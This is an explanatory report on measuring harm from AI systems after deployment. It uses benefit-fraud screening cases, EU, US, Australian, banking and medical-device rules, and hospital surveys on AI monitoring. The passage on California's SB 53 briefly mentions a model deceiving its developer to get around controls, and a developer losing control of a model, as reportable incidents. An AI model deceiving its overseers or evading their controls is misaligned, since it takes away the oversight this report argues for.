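# Measuring what AI systems do after deployment, and using the results to govern them

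## What counts as a risk outcome, and what shows that one occurred

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an artificial intelligence (AI) system once people have begun to use it for real work. AI systems now help to screen job applicants, support courts and health services, and select benefit claims for investigation. The organisations that run them usually have rules, approvals and checks against harm, together called AI governance. Monitoring is how anyone would find out whether this governance works.

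Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), define post-deployment monitoring broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They include any type of measurement made once a system is in at least partial working operation, so measurements from a small pilot on live cases qualify. Anything an organisation measures earlier is a pre-deployment metric, such as a benchmark score (the result on a standard set of test tasks), a red-team result (what people found when they deliberately attacked the system) or accuracy on held-out data (past cases that the developers kept out of training).

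A risk outcome is a harm that a deployed system caused or prevented, expressed as a count or a rate among those exposed to it. Much of the measurement done after deployment does not measure harm. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper in favour of independent certification, notes that assurance work almost everywhere evaluates a model's outputs rather than the effects of its deployment on people and institutions over time. Those effects include risk outcomes.

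### Five things an organisation may know

A hypothetical benefits office has bought a tool that scores every new claim and flags the suspicious ones. When the tool flags a claim, payment stops until a staff member has reviewed it. The office knows the following:

| Kind of knowledge | What the office has | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | "Find incorrect claims before money goes out" | What is the tool for? |
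| Controls on file | A signed approval and an impact assessment | Who agreed to it, and which risks did they consider? |
| Test score | 90% of past claims classified correctly | How did the tool do on cases whose answers the developers already had? |
| System behaviour | The tool flags 4% of claims | What does the tool do in use? |
| Risk outcome | Nothing: nobody has counted the people who wrongly lost payments, or for how long | Who came to harm, and how badly? |

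The first four rows don't imply the fifth. Suppose the office handles 100,000 claims a year and the tool is still 90% accurate in live use. It then misjudges 10,000 claims and flags 4,000. Every flag could be right, and all 10,000 mistakes could be bad claims that the tool missed, in which case 14% of all claims are bad. Or all 4,000 flags could be on honest claimants and the other 6,000 mistakes could be missed bad claims, in which case 6% are bad. Someone who knows both the test score and the flag rate therefore can't tell whether the number of wrongly flagged people is 0, 4,000 or somewhere in between.

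The 90% may not hold up, either. Amsterdam built a real tool of this kind, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the past cases in its training data were labeled "investigation worthy", while the city's existing process flagged only about 7% of people, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by investigative journalists at Lighthouse Reports. In the live pilot, the tool flagged too many people. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city had set the flagging threshold too low, which would be unsurprising given the unusual mix of cases in the training data.

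Even if the benefits office works out exactly which flags were wrong, it has learned only how the system behaves. Whether a wrong flag harms a claimant depends on what the office does with it. The claimant loses nothing if a reviewer clears the flag the same afternoon, but may be unable to pay the rent if it sits in a queue for six weeks.

Something close to the missing fifth row exists for a real benefit, although the technique was data matching rather than AI. In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used airline travel data to look for people who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit. It stopped payments to 23,794 claimants while it made enquiries. Beforehand, a cross-government board had reviewed the plan, a pilot had gone well, and an equality impact assessment had predicted only a small administrative burden for eligible people. The National Audit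 Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) shows that by April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 9,010 of these claimants as ineligible and 8,829 as eligible. It had cleared another 5,327 because payroll records showed them working in the UK. In total, 14,156 people, or 59% of those whose payments were stopped, passed HMRC's checks.

HMRC could not tell the auditors how long these claimants went without the money on average, because it had no data on the time it took to reinstate payments. The number affected also depends on who is counted. The National Audit Office's press summary, *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, gives a figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants, which appears to leave out the 5,327 cleared through payroll records. The 14,156 may also include a few people who were not entitled, because HMRC had by then relaxed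 its checks and let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

### What a count of harm needs

A count of harms means little without its exposure, which is the number of uses, people, decisions or miles it covers. HMRC had predicted that its enquiries would catch some eligible people, but fewer than 1% of all Child Benefit recipients. The prediction came true, since the 14,156 eligible people caught were roughly 0.2% of the about 6.9 million families that receive the benefit. Among people whose payments HMRC stopped, the rate was 59%. Both figures are correct, but a manager deciding whether to stop payments before or after an enquiry needs the 59% figure.

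Outsiders often cannot get data on exposure. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, and refer the riskiest to staff. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes its purpose and safeguards, but DWP withholds the frequency and scale of its use, citing an exemption in freedom-of-information law.

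A harm rate also needs to be compared with what would have happened without the system, or under the previous one. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the same model, reports that the model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent requests than a random sample. This shows that the model picks better than chance, but not whether claimants are better off than before, because the earlier practice was to see every claimant face to face before paying an advance, not to draw a random sample.

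The 2.9 also rests on a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the outcome of interest because it is easier to get. DWP counts a referral as correct when staff refuse the payment, so the model's score goes up if they refuse an honest claimant by mistake. Staff see no risk scores and receive a mix of high-risk and control cases without knowing which is which. This makes them less likely to refuse people merely because the model picked them, but a wrongful refusal is still recorded as detected fraud.

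DWP reports another figure that is closer to a risk outcome. Claimants whom the model referred and staff then approved waited a median of one day for their money, compared with same-day payment for requests that no fraud control had picked out. That delay is modest, but the figure leaves out honest people whom staff refused, and a median doesn't show the longest waits.

Different parties hold the data that could fill such gaps. The provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on its own customers, patients or cases. In the invented example, a software company is the provider and the benefits office is the deployer. The company may be able to see every score, but the office holds the payment records, and only the claimant knows about the missed rent. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected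 Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, sort the information similarly. Companies that host AI models usually know which businesses and sectors use them, and application developers know how people use the applications. Information about impacts and incidents has to come from incident reports, surveys of affected people or social and economic statistics. They want these sources linked because, without the links, no one could connect a harm to a particular use of a system.

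The HMRC case shows how one organisation can act on another's results without knowing that the method behind them has changed. The Home Office, the interior ministry, did the matching and HMRC acted on the results. The matching covered absences over the previous 12 months in the pilot but five years in the rollout, and HMRC discovered the change only after it had started stopping payments.

### Early signs and harm already done

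A lagging indicator records harm that has already happened. For the benefits office, it would be the number of eligible people who lost a payment and the number of days they went without it. A leading indicator changes earlier and suggests that harm is coming or has begun. Examples include a jump in the share of claims the tool flags, a growing review queue and more phone calls.

HMRC's weekly figures, published by the National Audit Office, include both kinds of indicator. In the week of 15 September 2025, the number of calls from affected claimants equalled 4% of open enquiries. Two weeks later it was 13%, and by early November it was 19%. HMRC recognised around the middle of October that it had to act, and it stopped opening new enquiries at the end of the month. Between the week the figure reached 13% and that pause, HMRC stopped payments to more than 14,000 further people. The lagging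 indicator came too late to help them, because by mid-November HMRC had finished only about three-quarters of the enquiries that ended in the claimant's favour, and most of those that went against the claimant took until January or February.

The evidence available in the first days of October did not clearly show that HMRC should stop. The calls had already reached 10% of open enquiries once, in August, when that meant only 85 calls and was probably not significant. Some callers may also have been ineligible people contesting a correct decision. Complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, which HMRC also watched, did not rise at all, perhaps because a few thousand unhappy families are a small share of 6.9 million. A leading indicator gives an earlier but less certain warning, and it works best when someone has decided beforehand which reading will prompt a closer look.

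### From a claim to a revised test

Measurements of either kind improve governance only if they change something. They do this through a feedback loop that runs from a claim to a measurement, a comparison of the two, a decision, and then a revised test.

The claim has to be made before release and be specific enough that later results could show it was wrong. The benefits office might write that the tool will cause no more than 200 eligible people a year to lose a payment, and none of them for longer than a week. Without such a claim, almost any later result can be called acceptable. HMRC's claim of a "small" burden had this weakness because HMRC gave no number of people or days.

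Without the measurement, the claim remains unconfirmed. The office may keep quoting its 90% in good faith for years because it has no newer figure.

Next, someone has to compare the measurement with the claim. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes this step in post-deployment assessment, which it describes as comparing real-world outcomes with the earlier risk analyses. An office that skips it may collect many figures and still not know whether things are going worse than it expected. Amsterdam made the comparison for a model that selected applicants for investigation. The city had wanted to investigate fewer applicants and to have a higher share of investigations prove justified. It had also found that its first model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than citizens, and it had reweighted the training data until that difference nearly disappeared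 in testing. In the live pilot of 2023, the number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance that one was justified barely changed from the old process. The bias also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

Amsterdam then shelved the tool. DWP found that its model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, although staff refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate. It kept the model running and undertook to retrain it. Both choices are debatable, but each followed from a result. When no decision follows, the harm continues while people monitor it. This seems to be a common worry among those who do the monitoring. Rao and colleagues report that participants at NIST's workshops noted a lack of guidance on what to do with the information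 once they detect an anomaly.

The last link is using the result in the next round of testing, because otherwise each new version can pass the same test and cause the same harm. Between its pilot and its rollout, HMRC had dropped an early check of payroll records because it lacked experienced staff. When it restarted in March 2026, it restored the check, gave people a month to reply before it stopped any payment, and opened only 50 new cases a week at first while a separate team reviewed how staff handled every case. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends the same approach in medicine. Hospitals and other adopting organisations would monitor safety in daily use, developers would monitor drift (a gradual change in how the system performs), and the findings would be used to change the requirements, training and evaluation of the next version.

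Others may also never learn the lesson. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch public register of algorithms, lists the tool's purpose, human checks and impact assessments, and marks it as out of use. When last updated in September 2025, the entry still included the claim that the model judges applications better than a member of staff, and it did not describe how the pilot ended. Amsterdam's own pilot had contradicted that claim, but another city that relied on the register to plan a similar tool would not find this out.

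The invented office is in a weaker position than any of these three bodies, because it has made no claim that could turn out to be false and has no count to check one against. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) drafts interview questions for outside assessors. They would ask how the office determines who benefits and who is harmed in real use, how much the tool improves on existing baselines, and what would cause the office to shut it down. Neither the approval nor the impact assessment contains the answers, so an assessor who saw only the files could not tell whether the tool harms anyone.

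## What laws and standards require to be measured after deployment

The benefits office could count the people who wrongly lost payments, but it may not be required to by any law or standard. Four questions help to establish what a particular rule requires: what the organisation must measure, who measures it, who sees the result, and whether anyone must act on the result.

Laws and standards can also impose process duties or result duties. A process duty requires an organisation to have a way of monitoring, such as a written plan, a person in charge or a set of logs, while a result duty requires it to report what the monitoring found, such as a count of harms, a rate or an account of one accident. If the office has written a monitoring plan but counted nobody, it may have met a process duty, but it has nothing to report under a result duty.

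### Monitoring under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its most detailed monitoring duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and decisions about public benefits. The invented office's tool would probably count as high-risk in an EU country.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage a high-risk system's risks throughout its life. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, sets out four steps. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimates the risks that may emerge in that use and in foreseeable misuse. It then uses data gathered after release to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", and adopts measures against the risks identified in the first step.

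The final step, read literally, leaves out any risk discovered only after release. A provider would struggle to rely on that reading, because Article 9 also requires it to reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which covers the whole list. A risk revealed by monitoring is also a known risk the next time the provider repeats the steps. A firmer limit is that the article covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. For example, if claimants go unpaid because the office has too few reviewers, the software company can't shorten the queue, though it can warn the office about it.

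Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies with the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. It could include harm to people, but the article doesn't require anyone to count that harm or to set a threshold for live use. Article 9, by contrast, requires providers to test a system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds".

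The provider has to put its monitoring plan in the technical documentation, but Article 72 doesn't require it to send the findings to anyone. The Commission was originally going to impose a binding template for the plan by February 2026. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The old wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* prints with the new, also called for a list of elements that every plan must include. The legislators made the change so that providers could tailor monitoring to their own organisations. Two providers of similar tools will probably measure different things as a result, so nobody will be able to compare their findings.

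The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and "shall suspend the use of that system". This is the Act's most direct link between a result and a decision. However, it depends on the deployer noticing a problem, and a provider's instructions might cover error messages and response times without mentioning stopped payments.

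Data-protection law can make bias hard to measure because it restricts the use of sensitive information, such as ethnicity, that an organisation needs to compare error rates between groups. Article 4a, added by the July amendment, lets deployers of high-risk systems use such information, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. But the permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

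### Serious incidents, and when the duties begin

Article 73 of the Act contains a result duty. A provider must report every serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The definition, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
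- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the time limits for reporting an incident, which run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is usually 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. A provider who doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first.

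After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, and the investigation "shall include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action". The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Once the authority receives the report, it has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

These reports will describe single events, and providers need not add how many people used the system without harm. The reports will also miss lesser harms, because the Act does not require providers to report incidents that are not serious, as the European Commission (2025) points out in draft guidance on the article. It is unclear whether a wrongly stopped benefit payment would count as serious. It might if unlawful discrimination caused it, but discrimination often shows up only when rates are compared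 across groups. In Amsterdam's pilot, women were more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and no single woman's case could have revealed this. A provider that never makes the comparison may therefore never become aware that it has something to report.

None of this appears to have any practical effect yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for incident reporting. The July amendment postponed three sections of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

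Articles 9 and 26 are in the postponed sections. Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but providers most likely have no monitoring or incident duties under them until the postponed sections apply. This is because the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, and so are the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is meant to check.

A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the invented office installed its tool in 2026 and did not significantly change its design, the tool could run for about four years before these duties applied.

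### Rules for the most capable models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers of the most capable ones, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have had to track and report serious incidents since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later.

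Many providers meet these duties by signing the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance, as the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, for instance by collecting user feedback and giving outside evaluators access. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

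The code also requires each signatory to give the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to update the report if later evidence seriously undermines that explanation. For its most capable models, a signatory generally has to send an update at least every six months. A provider may therefore have to revisit its original argument for release because of evidence from live use, which Article 72 doesn't explicitly require for high-risk systems. However, the code doesn't specify a harm rate that the report must include.

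California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the developer loses control of a model. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt, if the model does so outside a test and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

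The largest developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their own models. The emergency office will publish anonymised summaries of incidents each year from 2027, but SB 53 doesn't let it halt a model in response to a report. These incidents should be very rare, so a year without reports would be weak evidence that a model is safe. The law mostly doesn't cover everyday harms, such as bad medical advice to one user.

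US federal commitments are at an earlier stage. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters (December 2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that the underlying accord, signed on 29 September, is voluntary. Internal controls are normally duties to follow a process, so auditors could check them without learning how often a model harms anyone, unless the standards also call for outcome data.

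### Rules for public bodies

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern federal agencies' use of AI. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, train its operators and keep people in charge of it. After deployment, they must monitor its performance and potential adverse effects, and give people affected by its decisions a way to have a human reconsider them.

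The agency does the measuring, even when a company supplied the system. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices, and they must stop using a high-impact system that lacks them unless a senior official grants a waiver. An agency may therefore have to switch off a system for lack of monitoring, but no fixed error rate would require it to do so. Each agency publishes an inventory of its AI uses and reports its waivers, but it doesn't have to publish how many people were harmed. It could get part of that count by recording how many appeals succeed.

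Rao and colleagues cite this memo for its continuous-monitoring requirements and also found that best practices and validated methods for monitoring are only beginning to emerge. An agency can therefore be required to monitor without having an established method to follow.

The Australian Government's *Statement 38*, part of a technical standard for government AI, gives agencies more detail on how to look for harm. Agencies must "monitor for unintended consequences", which typically includes tracing how people use the system's outputs, analysing data "for recurring harms" and checking whether some groups are not using the system at all. That last check would help an office that receives complaints only from claimants who know how to complain. Agencies must also measure performance and drift against metrics defined in advance. Like the American memo, the statement doesn't require agencies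 to report their findings to anyone outside.

### Two older regimes that ask for outcomes

Banks were checking statistical models against actual outcomes long before the AI Act. From 2011, US regulators' main guidance on this was a letter called SR 11-7. It described back-testing, in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period not used to build the model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026.

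The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis, which "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes". Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 new borrowers will default within a year, but 500 do. The bank compares the gap with the performance threshold it has set and considers whether to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance recommends the same checks on models bought from vendors. It also calls for independent experts with enough standing in the bank to bring about changes.

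This is close to the feedback loop that the benefits office lacks, but it measures a different outcome. The guidance defines model risk as potential "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are mainly about the bank's own losses, errors and decisions. A creditworthy applicant whom the model rejects never gets a loan, so they can't appear among the 500 defaults or the borrowers who repaid.

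The 2026 version is also weaker than its subject suggests. It mentions back-testing only once, as one possible type of outcomes analysis. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) notes that the new version ties the amount of effort to a model's complexity, importance and extent of use, while the 2011 text gave no guidance on this. It is aimed mostly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It covers ordinary machine learning but not generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the regulators have promised to seek public comment on how banks should manage the risks of these and other AI models.

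Medical-device law imposes stronger duties to measure results than the AI Act does. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's safety and performance throughout its life. Article 72 of the AI Act closely follows this part of the regulation but leaves out several other requirements. Under the device rules, the manufacturer's surveillance plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer must also write a periodic safety report, at least yearly for the higher-risk classes and at least every two years for the class below. The report must show exposure to the device by giving sales volume, an estimate of how many people use it and, where practicable, how often they use it.

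The regulation also covers harms that look minor individually. Suppose a hospital uses software to help read scans, and its manufacturer expects two false alarms per thousand scans that lead to an unnecessary but harmless repeat scan. If the rate rises to four, no single repeat scan is a serious incident, but the manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase to the authorities if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and may lead to unacceptable risks to patients. The authorities can then require the manufacturer to act. The manufacturer's plan must specify in advance how it will recognise an increase and over what period.

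For AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act requires extra reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so deaths and injuries are reported mainly under the medical device rules. Reporting under those rules still depends on somebody noticing the event. A hospital may notice that it repeated a scan, but it can take years to discover that the software missed a tumour.

### Voluntary standards

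Organisations that these laws don't cover often adopt a voluntary standard, and many that are covered use one to organise the work. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends monitoring plans that collect users' feedback and provide for appeals, incident response and taking a system out of service. It also recommends telling affected communities about incidents and errors. The organisation chooses what to measure, and the framework doesn't require it to report the results to a regulator.

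ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is stricter in form because an outside body can certify compliance. The organisation must decide what it will monitor and how, carry out internal audits, have its managers review the results and correct failures to meet the standard. A certificate shows that an auditor found these arrangements in order. The standard doesn't set a maximum rate of harm, so two certified organisations could have very different rates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* observes that the standard primarily addresses AI built for narrow purposes. A general-purpose model may have uses that nobody listed when deciding what to monitor.

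IEC 31010, an older standard on risk assessment methods for any field, comes closer to the missing step because it provides for comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones when reviewing an assessment. For the benefits office, this would mean comparing a forecast, such as 200 wrongly stopped payments a year, with the actual number. The standard does not require the office to publish either figure.

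### Process duties and result duties compared

Many of the duties below to report results concern single serious events. New York City's hiring-audit law instead requires employers to publish figures on how automated hiring tools select candidates from different groups, but those figures describe the tools' behaviour, not harm.

| Instrument | Force | Duty to have a monitoring process | Duty to report a result |
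|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 72 | Law; in practice probably from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider analyses performance data under a plan and uses it in managing risk | No routine report of findings |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Law, from the same dates | Deployer monitors the system and keeps logs | Deployer reports risks and serious incidents to the provider and authorities |
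| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Law; in practice probably from the same dates | Provider investigates each serious incident and corrects the cause | Provider reports each serious incident within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet duties in force since August 2025 | Provider monitors its models after release | Serious incidents and updated risk reports go to the AI Office |
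| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Largest developers publish and follow a safety framework | Critical safety incidents go to the state; the largest developers add summaries of internal-use risks |
| US memo M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies | Agency monitors high-impact AI for poor performance and adverse effects | Inventory and waivers, but no count of harms |
| Australia, Statement 38 | Mandatory wording for government agencies | Agency monitors drift, safety and unintended consequences | None in the statement |
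| US bank guidance, SR 26-2 | Guidance, not enforceable | Bank compares model outputs with real outcomes | None |
| EU medical-device regulation | Law | Manufacturer sets indicators and thresholds in a surveillance plan | Serious incidents and significant trends go to authorities; most devices also need periodic safety reports with estimated use |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Organisation plans and carries out monitoring | None; it recommends telling affected people about incidents |
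| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Organisation chooses measures, audits itself and corrects failures | No required public figure for harm |
| IEC 31010 | Voluntary | Organisation compares predicted with actual outcomes | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Safety teams and outside auditors due by 31 December 2026; control standards by 31 January 2027 | Depends on the standards |

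## What organisations say they measure

Few of these rules require anyone to count harm, so organisations mostly decide for themselves what to measure after deployment. In surveys and interviews, they say they measure activity as well as system behaviour and harm. Activity measures record only that people did something, such as reviewing a model or setting up a committee.

### Hospitals in the United States

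The fullest figures come from US hospitals, whose trade association surveys them every year about information technology. Its 2024 survey included questions on predictive AI, which estimates things like a patient's risk of developing sepsis or missing an appointment. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 2,253 of 4,376 non-federal general hospitals responded (51.5%). The association sent the questionnaire to chief executives and asked them to pass it to whoever knew most about health IT.

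Hospitals had to state what share of their predictive models they had evaluated using their own data. They answered separately for accuracy, for bias and for "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". The possible answers were all models, most, some, few, none and don't know. Hospitals with predictive AI built into their electronic health records answered as follows:

| Type of evaluation, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
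|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| After implementation | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The 58% figure must be from 2024, because the 2023 survey didn't ask about evaluation after implementation. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a separate analysis of the same data, also dates the figure to 2024.

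Only about 3% of hospitals had evaluated no models after implementation (100% minus the first and last columns). Many more didn't know. If all of those hospitals were monitoring most of their models, the 58% would rise to 76%. The person answering was typically the chief information officer, who may not hear about a check that the cardiology department runs. But 97% of the hospitals could name someone accountable for evaluating AI, and 66% had a dedicated committee or task force. So at some hospitals, someone was accountable for evaluation, but the person answering didn't know whether any monitoring took place.

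Thorough evaluation was less common than the first column of the table suggests. Everson and colleagues counted a hospital as doing a type of evaluation only if it did so for most or all of its models. By that standard, 46.7% of hospitals did all three types and 32.6% did none, although some of those counted as doing none may have evaluated a few models. The sample also included hospitals whose models run outside the health record, and 53.3% of this wider group monitored most or all of their models after deployment.

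Among independent hospitals, 38% monitored all or most models after implementation, compared with 62% of hospitals in a larger health system. For-profit hospitals reported the highest rate, 81%, and gave almost the same figure for accuracy and bias (83% each). This pattern could arise if a few large chains each gave one answer for all their hospitals, which would mean there are fewer separate monitoring programmes than hospitals.

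None of these percentages shows what the evaluations found or what hospitals did about it. Two hospitals could each find that their sepsis model missed half the cases, and they would give the same answer even if one kept using the model and the other switched it off. A hospital that checked "most models" may also have left out the most important ones. For example, a hospital with ten models could check nine that predict missed appointments and skip the one that predicts sepsis.

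The wording has since changed, making harm harder to separate out. In the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the last item became "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact". Impact could include harm to patients, but one answer covers impact, accuracy and bias together. A hospital that compares death rates before and after introducing a tool would therefore give the same answer as one that rechecks the tool's accuracy once a year. The 2026 questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026) keeps this wording. It also has questions on whether the hospital routinely uses particular tools, such as sepsis alerts and programs that flag bleeding in head scans, but none on whether it monitors those tools.

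Since 2025 the association has asked the same evaluation question about generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) uses the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate, to report adoption but not evaluation. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and describes this as more than double the 2024 rate. However, the 2024 figure of about 32% covered only tools built into the health record. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, so adoption on the same definition nearly doubled. The most common tool, which 73% of hospitals had, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. The 2024 evaluation figures don't cover any of these generative AI tools.

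Hospitals that evaluate their predictive models more thoroughly may be slower to adopt generative AI. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Among these, hospitals that did all three types of evaluation for most of their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be current users than hospitals that did one type. Hospitals that did none were also less likely to be current users than those that did one, so caution can't be the whole explanation.

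### What hospitals mean by evaluation

Interviews give a better idea of what a "yes" in the survey means. In May and June 2026 the hospital group UPMC and the firm KLAS Research interviewed 27 US health-care leaders. According to TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers*, 93% of them had deployed AI from outside suppliers, and 92% of those had evaluated it. But some used "validation" to mean making sure that a tool worked within staff routines, while others used it to mean assessing accuracy, bias, drift and clinical safety over time.

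When these leaders judged whether a tool was worthwhile, they most often cited efficiency and productivity, followed by return on investment and clinical outcomes. Only one described their organisation's AI strategy as advanced, meaning it had a measurable impact at scale. With 27 people, each answer moves a percentage by almost four points, so these figures are rough.

Measuring efficiency does not measure harm. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork and messaging. Workload, efficiency, use by staff, safety and later outcomes did not consistently improve together. Some tools produced text that was good on average but contained serious errors or took a lot of work to check. A hospital that measures only the minutes a note-writing tool saves could therefore miss a wrong drug dose in a note.

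The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, brought together leaders from several health-care organisations to discuss monitoring. In IHI's *AI Monitoring*, the group recommends tracking a model's statistical performance, what happens to patients, and whether clinicians use the tool, because an accurate model may still not benefit patients. Measuring what happens to patients means linking each prediction to later events such as a readmission or a death, which takes time, data and expertise. The group says that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews, and that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

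### How radiologists check their tools

Radiology should be one of the easier fields in which to monitor AI, because it has more approved AI products than any other medical specialty and the AI's output can usually be compared with a radiologist's written report. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists between April and June 2024, six in the United States and 10 in Europe. They had invited 36 people with experience of AI or an interest in it.

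Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI. Many of their projects were still in early validation, so the lack of monitoring was not necessarily neglect. More of the tools may have gone into routine use since 2024. Most participants described how they had initially evaluated a tool and how they might adapt that method for continuous use.

They most often described comparing the AI's results on past scans with the radiologists' reports. This measures system behaviour and treats the report as correct. The report can be wrong, and if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing it, the two may agree for that reason. The comparison also takes a lot of time. One US radiologist used software to extract diagnoses from the reports automatically and so could check many more scans, but others doubted that such software was reliable enough.

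Some departments asked radiologists to flag cases that the AI got wrong, for example by saving them to a shared folder or clicking a button to agree or disagree. Participants said that busy colleagues often didn't bother, and that people were more likely to click when the AI was wrong than when it was right. These reports can't give a reliable error rate, because the department doesn't know how many errors went unreported or how many correct results nobody confirmed.

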